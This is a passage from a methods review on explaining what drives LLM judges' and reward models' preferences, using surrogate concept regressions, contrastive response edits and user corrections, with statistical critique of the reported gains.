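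| Judge | Surrogate's accuracy | Writer | Win rate, top concepts | Win rate, random concepts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | GPT-4o-mini | 85.9% | 65.1% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.4% | 44.1% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | GPT-4o-mini | 68.7% | 58.6% | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.4% | 45.8% | 11.6 |
| QRM (reward model) | 69.6% | GPT-4o-mini | 55.1% | 44.1% | 11.0 |
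| QRM (reward model) | 69.6% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.1% | 36.0% | 14.1 |

The top concepts beat the random ones in all six rows, which is good evidence that the explanations contain something the judges respond to. A surrogate that had only memorised chance patterns in its training sample would not have produced this result.

Concepts from more accurate surrogates didn't always produce larger gains. The surrogate for QRM is about ten points less accurate than the one for GPT-4o, yet its concepts produced gains at least as large. This looks like evidence that a surrogate with mediocre accuracy can give a good explanation.

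But three targets are too few to establish a pattern, and the differences are small. With 400 requests, the standard error of a gain is about 2 points for GPT-4o and up to 3.5 points for QRM, so it's unclear from these data which of the two gained more.

The result also depends on how ties are counted. GPT-4o tied on between 60% and 75% of comparisons and QRM on about 1%. Because a tie counts as half a win regardless of the prompt, ties pull GPT-4o's gains towards zero. If only decided comparisons count, the gains become 24 and 29 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 23 and 41 for GPT-4o, and 11 and 14 for QRM, so the least accurate surrogate, QRM's, has the smallest gains. Leaving out ties is arguably closer to how the surrogates for LLM judges were fitted, since the researchers used only pairs with consistent verdicts. However, it also means comparing the two prompts on different sets of requests.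 The experiment therefore gives no firm answer on whether more accurate surrogates give better explanations.

For QRM, much of the gain comes from the random concepts making answers worse. When Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the answers, those that followed the top concepts won 50.1% of the time against plain answers, so following the explanation didn't improve them. Those that followed random concepts won only 36.0% of the time. Domain-specific concepts in this study include "recipe modification" and "avoiding self-promotion", and an LLM that tries to include four of those in an answer may easily go off topic. A stricter control would use concepts that sound as generally desirable as the top four but have low weights.

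The prompt may also have changed more than the four concepts. The weights are all below 0.25. If an answer beat the plain one on all four concepts and matched it on everything else, a surrogate using comparison scores would therefore give it at most a 73% chance of winning (the logistic function of 4 × 0.25). But Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred GPT-4o-mini's guided answers 85.9% of the time. Either the weights are too small, which is quite likely because the L1 penalty shrinks them, or the guided answers also improved in other ways. For example, an answer that shows more expertise will probably also be longer and more detailed, and the judge may have been rewarding that.

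Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had proposed and scored the concepts, was also more likely than the other judges to recognise the effect of a word like "expertise" in the prompt.

### Using people's concepts to settle inconsistent verdicts

The first test used only models as judges. A second test by Calderon and colleagues comes closer to people's reasons. They took pairs of responses on which an LLM judge's verdict changed with the order, asked an LLM which response better follows four given concepts, and checked how often its answer matched the human choice.

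An unresolved pair counts as half right, so a gain of 5 points means the LLM agreed with people on 55% of these pairs. The four concepts came from the explanation for people, the explanation for the judge, or the concepts that people weighted most heavily relative to the judge. The researchers also tried random concepts, and asked an LLM which response was better without naming any concepts.

Calderon and colleagues tried this on five sets of inconsistent verdicts with two LLMs, which makes ten combinations. In two of these, the model without concepts would only repeat the question that had produced the inconsistent verdicts, so its gain is zero by definition. These are the averages over the other eight:

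| What the LLM received | Average gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 3.8 | 1.5–6.2 |
| Random concepts | 3.3 | 1.7–5.2 |
| Concepts the judge weighs | 4.6 | 2.1–7.3 |
| Concepts people weigh | 5.2 | 3.8–6.3 |
| Concepts people weigh more than the judge does | 6.9 | 4.0–10.8 |

The averages are in the hoped-for order, and in every combination the last strategy beat asking without concepts. This is the study's best evidence that the surrogate has learned about people in particular and not just about good answers.

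The gains from people's own top concepts are much less impressive, averaging only 1.4 points more than the gains from asking again without any concepts. In one case they were smaller than the gains without concepts. When Gemini 1.5 Flash resolved its own inconsistent verdicts from step-by-step reasoning, it gained 5.7 points with people's concepts, 6.2 with none and 3.3 with random ones. On GPT-4o-mini's inconsistent verdicts, it gained 4.7 points with either random concepts or none. Calderon and colleagues compare the explanations mainly with random concepts, which makes the explanations look slightly better than they should, because random concepts did a little worse than none.

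The individual figures are also noisy. The largest gain, 10.8 points, was measured only on the 10.7% of pairs where the judge's verdicts were inconsistent. If those pairs came from the 3,200 comparisons used for the regression, there were about 340 of them, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. A 10.8-point gain on those pairs would raise the judge's accuracy across all pairs by only about 1.2 points.

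More fundamentally, nobody changed a response, so this is another test of prediction, which a concept that merely accompanies the real reason can pass.

### Changing one property at a time

To separate confidence from expertise, a researcher needs pairs of responses that differ in one but not the other. If a dataset of past choices contains few such pairs, an LLM can write more.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) tests how 15 attributes, including clarity, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, affect reward models' preferences. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the words in a response related to it, then rewrites the response around those words to make the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. If the reward model's preference flips, the attribute counts as strongly relevant to the original choice.

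In an illustration of the method, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The winning answer suggests revising bonding types and practising with a friend. A vaguer version scores lower but still wins, while a version that suggests copying from the friend loses. Together, the two edits reveal more about the choice than a weight on "helpfulness" would.

The researchers then calculated how often each attribute flipped the preferences of three small reward models. One result is a partial check against a known answer, because only one of the three models had comparisons about harmlessness in its training data. On responses to harmful requests, that model stood out because its preference was especially likely to flip when the winning response became worse on harmlessness or on refusing to answer.

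Whether an edit flips the preference depends on how far apart the two responses scored to begin with. If the winner leads by 3 points, an edit that lowers its score by 1 point doesn't change the preference, but the same edit reverses a lead of half a point. This matters less within one dataset, because all 15 edits start from the same pairs, but it makes flip rates hard to compare between datasets. Jiang and colleagues found edits that flipped the preference in both directions (by worsening the winner and by improving the loser) for 69% and 80% of comparisons in two datasets of short answers. In a third dataset, where they had kept only pairs with a clear winner, the figure was 33%.

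Flip rates also hide edits that change the score in the wrong direction. One request concerned betting on dog fights, and the winning response avoided a direct answer. When GPT-4o made that response disrespectful or added false information, the reward model gave it a higher score. Because the response still won, such an edit counts as weakly relevant, just like one with no effect. The researchers acknowledge this limit and found the odd preference only by reading the underlying scores. They report similar behaviour in two larger reward models.

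The list of attributes is fixed in advance, as it was for the hand-picked surrogates described earlier. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose its own reasons for a reward model's choice, such as "provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process". Two edits test each reason. One adds the behaviour it describes to the losing response, which should raise that response's score, and the other removes the behaviour from the winning response, which should lower its score. A reason passes only if both scores move as expected.

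Further training uses the reasons that pass as examples to follow and those that fail as examples to avoid. These results are for one of the three reward models studied, with 300 unseen pairs and three reasons per pair. The column on identifying the winner shows how often another LLM, told only the reason, could pick the response the reward model preferred.

| Source of the reasons | Identifies the winner | Passes when added | Passes when removed | Passes both |
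|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from the fixed list | 74.5% | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer before training on test results | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| RewardExplainer after training on test results | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

In the first two rows, attributes from the fixed list and GPT-4o's own reasons identified the winner equally often, but GPT-4o's reasons passed the two-way test far more often. Judging the two sets of reasons by prediction alone would have missed this difference.

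Even the best explainer's reasons failed the two-way test about half the time, although they pointed to the right response in 92% of cases. Identifying the winner was fairly easy, because the explainer already knew which response had won and only had to describe a real difference between the two. An LLM that proposes concepts for a surrogate after seeing the winners is in roughly the same position.

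Several of the pass rates for a single direction are well below 50%, the rate expected if edits moved scores at random. Before editing, He and colleagues discard reasons that don't clearly distinguish the two responses, and they presumably count these as failures. A low rate therefore reflects both wrong descriptions and real differences that don't affect the reward model's score. Even a tiny change in the expected direction also seems to count as a full success.

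#### When an edit changes more than it should

An edit supports a reason only if it changes nothing but the feature that reason names. GPT-5-mini made the edits in the evaluation. On 50 sampled pairs, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of such edits above 9 out of 10 on average, but the printed examples show that a highly rated method can still change something else important.

In one example, the request is "Why can cattle fly?" and the losing response says that cattle have wings or the ability to fly but can't fly naturally. The explanation being tested is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly." to the start raises the score from 0.3 to 3.0. This makes the response more direct, but it also adds the correct answer to a response that had muddled it, so much of the 2.7-point rise may come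 from the added correctness.

The edit in the other direction is cleaner. The winning response opens by saying that cattle cannot fly, and the edited version gives the same facts but moves that conclusion to the end. The edit lowers the score by 1.3 points, which is probably a fairer estimate of how much directness affects the score here. This is a good reason to test edits in both directions and to report the size of each change as well as its sign.

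Rewriting by an LLM can also leave other traces, such as smoother grammar or phrases the LLM often uses. He et al. cite an earlier method that corrects for this with a double rewrite. The LLM rewrites the edited response again to restore the original property, and the researcher compares the two rewritten versions, since both carry the same traces.

Single edits can also reveal a preference that no developer would want. In one example, two responses give wrong answers to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where v is −1. One works through several steps and gets 24, while the other just states 4. The reward model preferred the response with the steps, and that response's score dropped by 3.6 points when an edit removed them. A surrogate's concept score for "clear working" might also have hinted that the model favors worked steps, but it wouldn't have shown that the model does so even when the answer is wrong.

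#### Repairing the reward model

An explanation of a model's faults is useful if it helps someone fix them. Using their explainer, He and colleagues found six suspected biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including biases toward padding, prestigious-sounding language, and repeating the user's details. They then took human comparisons, added one of these features to the losing response without changing its substance, and retrained reward models on the edited comparisons.

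Retraining on the targeted data raised RM-Mistral's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses that exploit such weaknesses, from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from having more data of any kind. On a second benchmark, which measures judging biases, the targeted data added 5.5 points and the ordinary data added 1.1. RM-Mistral got slightly worse at general evaluation, dropping from 63.5% to 62.2%.

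That control makes this downstream test more convincing, but the test still assesses all six suspected biases together. If prestigious language had never influenced the reward model, training against it would have done little harm, and the overall figures would look much the same.

### Refitting the surrogate

Refitting, mentioned earlier as a way to find fragile reasons, needs no new judgements, and how much a surrogate's list should change between samples is easy to estimate roughly. Suppose a shared concept has a score of 1 or −1 on half of the 3,200 comparisons and 0 on the rest, and is unrelated to the other concepts. If choices are close to even, an ordinary logistic regression estimates its weight with a standard error of about

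$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{3200\times 0.25\times 0.5}}=0.05$$

Two such concepts with true weights of 0.14 and 0.10 would then be ranked in the wrong order in about 29% of new samples, or 36% if their scores had a correlation of 0.6.

The weight of a concept that belongs to a single domain is estimated from only 400 comparisons, so its standard error is about 0.14, as large as the weight itself. This is a serious concern for Calderon and colleagues' explanations, because such concepts top the list in most domains. An L1 penalty removes many of the accidental weights, but among dozens of candidates, those that survive will tend to be the ones inflated by chance. The concepts at the top of a domain's list could therefore change a good deal with another 400 comparisons.

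The calculation above assumes that the concepts and their scores stay fixed, but an LLM proposed the concepts from random batches, and a second run might produce different ones. A full test would repeat the whole process, from discovering the concepts to refitting the model, and check which reasons appear every time.

He and colleagues trained their explainer three times from different random seeds for one reward model. The share of reasons that passed both edits was 42.9%, 44.5% and 44.1%. This stable success rate is reassuring about the training method, but the reasons themselves may not be stable, because the three explainers could each be right about 44% of the time about different things.

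The settings researchers choose also matter, as the earlier results for different penalties showed. A concept that appears under every reasonable penalty deserves more confidence than one that appears under only one.

### Putting the explanation to people

Most tests that change a response use a model as the judge. Success in these tests is weak evidence of how people would react, because they may not notice an edit that moves a reward model's score by two points, or may dislike it.

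Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct the explanation themselves. For many pairs of options, an LLM first writes reasons for choosing each one, then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films. The researchers link each dimension to a direction in an embedding and use a person's choices to set ten weights, which gives a small surrogate for that person.

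In two pre-registered experiments, 450 people made 20 choices each about moral dilemmas, and 449 people did the same about films. After each choice, some participants saw what the model inferred about them on three of the dimensions, for example that they love highly emotional films. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could move it to a different point on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The model then fitted its weights to the choices and corrections together.

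| Change in accuracy on held-out choices | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Re-rating inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

*Changes in percentage points. The last two rows compare the model with corrections to the model with named dimensions alone.*

Accuracy improved in three of the four cases with corrections, so the people must have known something about their own preferences that 20 choices had not yet shown. This resembles the test of stated reasons proposed earlier. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

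In the exception, where participants could only keep or remove inferences about films, the corrections didn't make the model more accurate. Yet participants preferred the corrected summary of their tastes by an average of 1.07 on a six-point scale, and they also rated the corrected model's predictions more highly. People can therefore like an explanation of their preferences and recognise themselves in it even when it is no better at predicting what they choose, so their approval is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

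The size of the benefit also depended on how much influence the model gave the corrections. The live experiment used a fixed amount, which Wojtowicz and colleagues later found was too large. The accuracy figures above come from a reanalysis that chose the amount by testing on other participants. The approval ratings come from the live version, so the two sets of results describe slightly different models.

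In another comparison in the same work, the researchers replaced the ten named dimensions with ten unnamed ones, chosen by a standard method to capture as much of the variation between options as possible. The named dimensions predicted choices somewhat better on moral dilemmas and about equally well on films, so using readable dimensions did not reduce accuracy. But because dimensions that nobody can describe predicted film choices just as well, the accuracy of the film predictions is not evidence that viewers had "emotional depth" in mind.

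Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to chatbot responses, but without participants. The dimensions it found, such as conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, overlapped much more than those for films or dilemmas. Their independence averaged 0.54 on a scale where 1 means fully independent, compared with 0.84 for films and 0.88 for dilemmas. They covered only 6% of the variation between responses, against about 15% in the other two domains. People might find it harder to correct inferences about chatbot answers, because a reader who liked an answer for its clarity may not be able to tell that structure wasn't the reason.

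Researchers could test a surrogate directly by showing people two versions of a response that differ in only one concept. With the clarity weight of 0.14 from the earlier example, the surrogate predicts that people will choose a version that is one point clearer and otherwise identical 53.5% of the time. Sharma and colleagues' experiment with misconceptions, in which crowdworkers chose between a correction and a convincing falsehood, comes fairly close to such a test, but the responses differed in more than one way.

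With about 800 judgements, a 53.5% preference for the clearer version would be two standard errors above chance, and about 1,600 judgements would make the test reasonably reliable. If people chose the clearer version 65% of the time, the surrogate would have the right reason but badly underestimate its effect. If they chose it 50% of the time, clarity was probably a proxy for something else. Other readers, who don't know why the text was edited, would need to score both versions on the remaining concepts to check that the edit didn't also change length or correctness.
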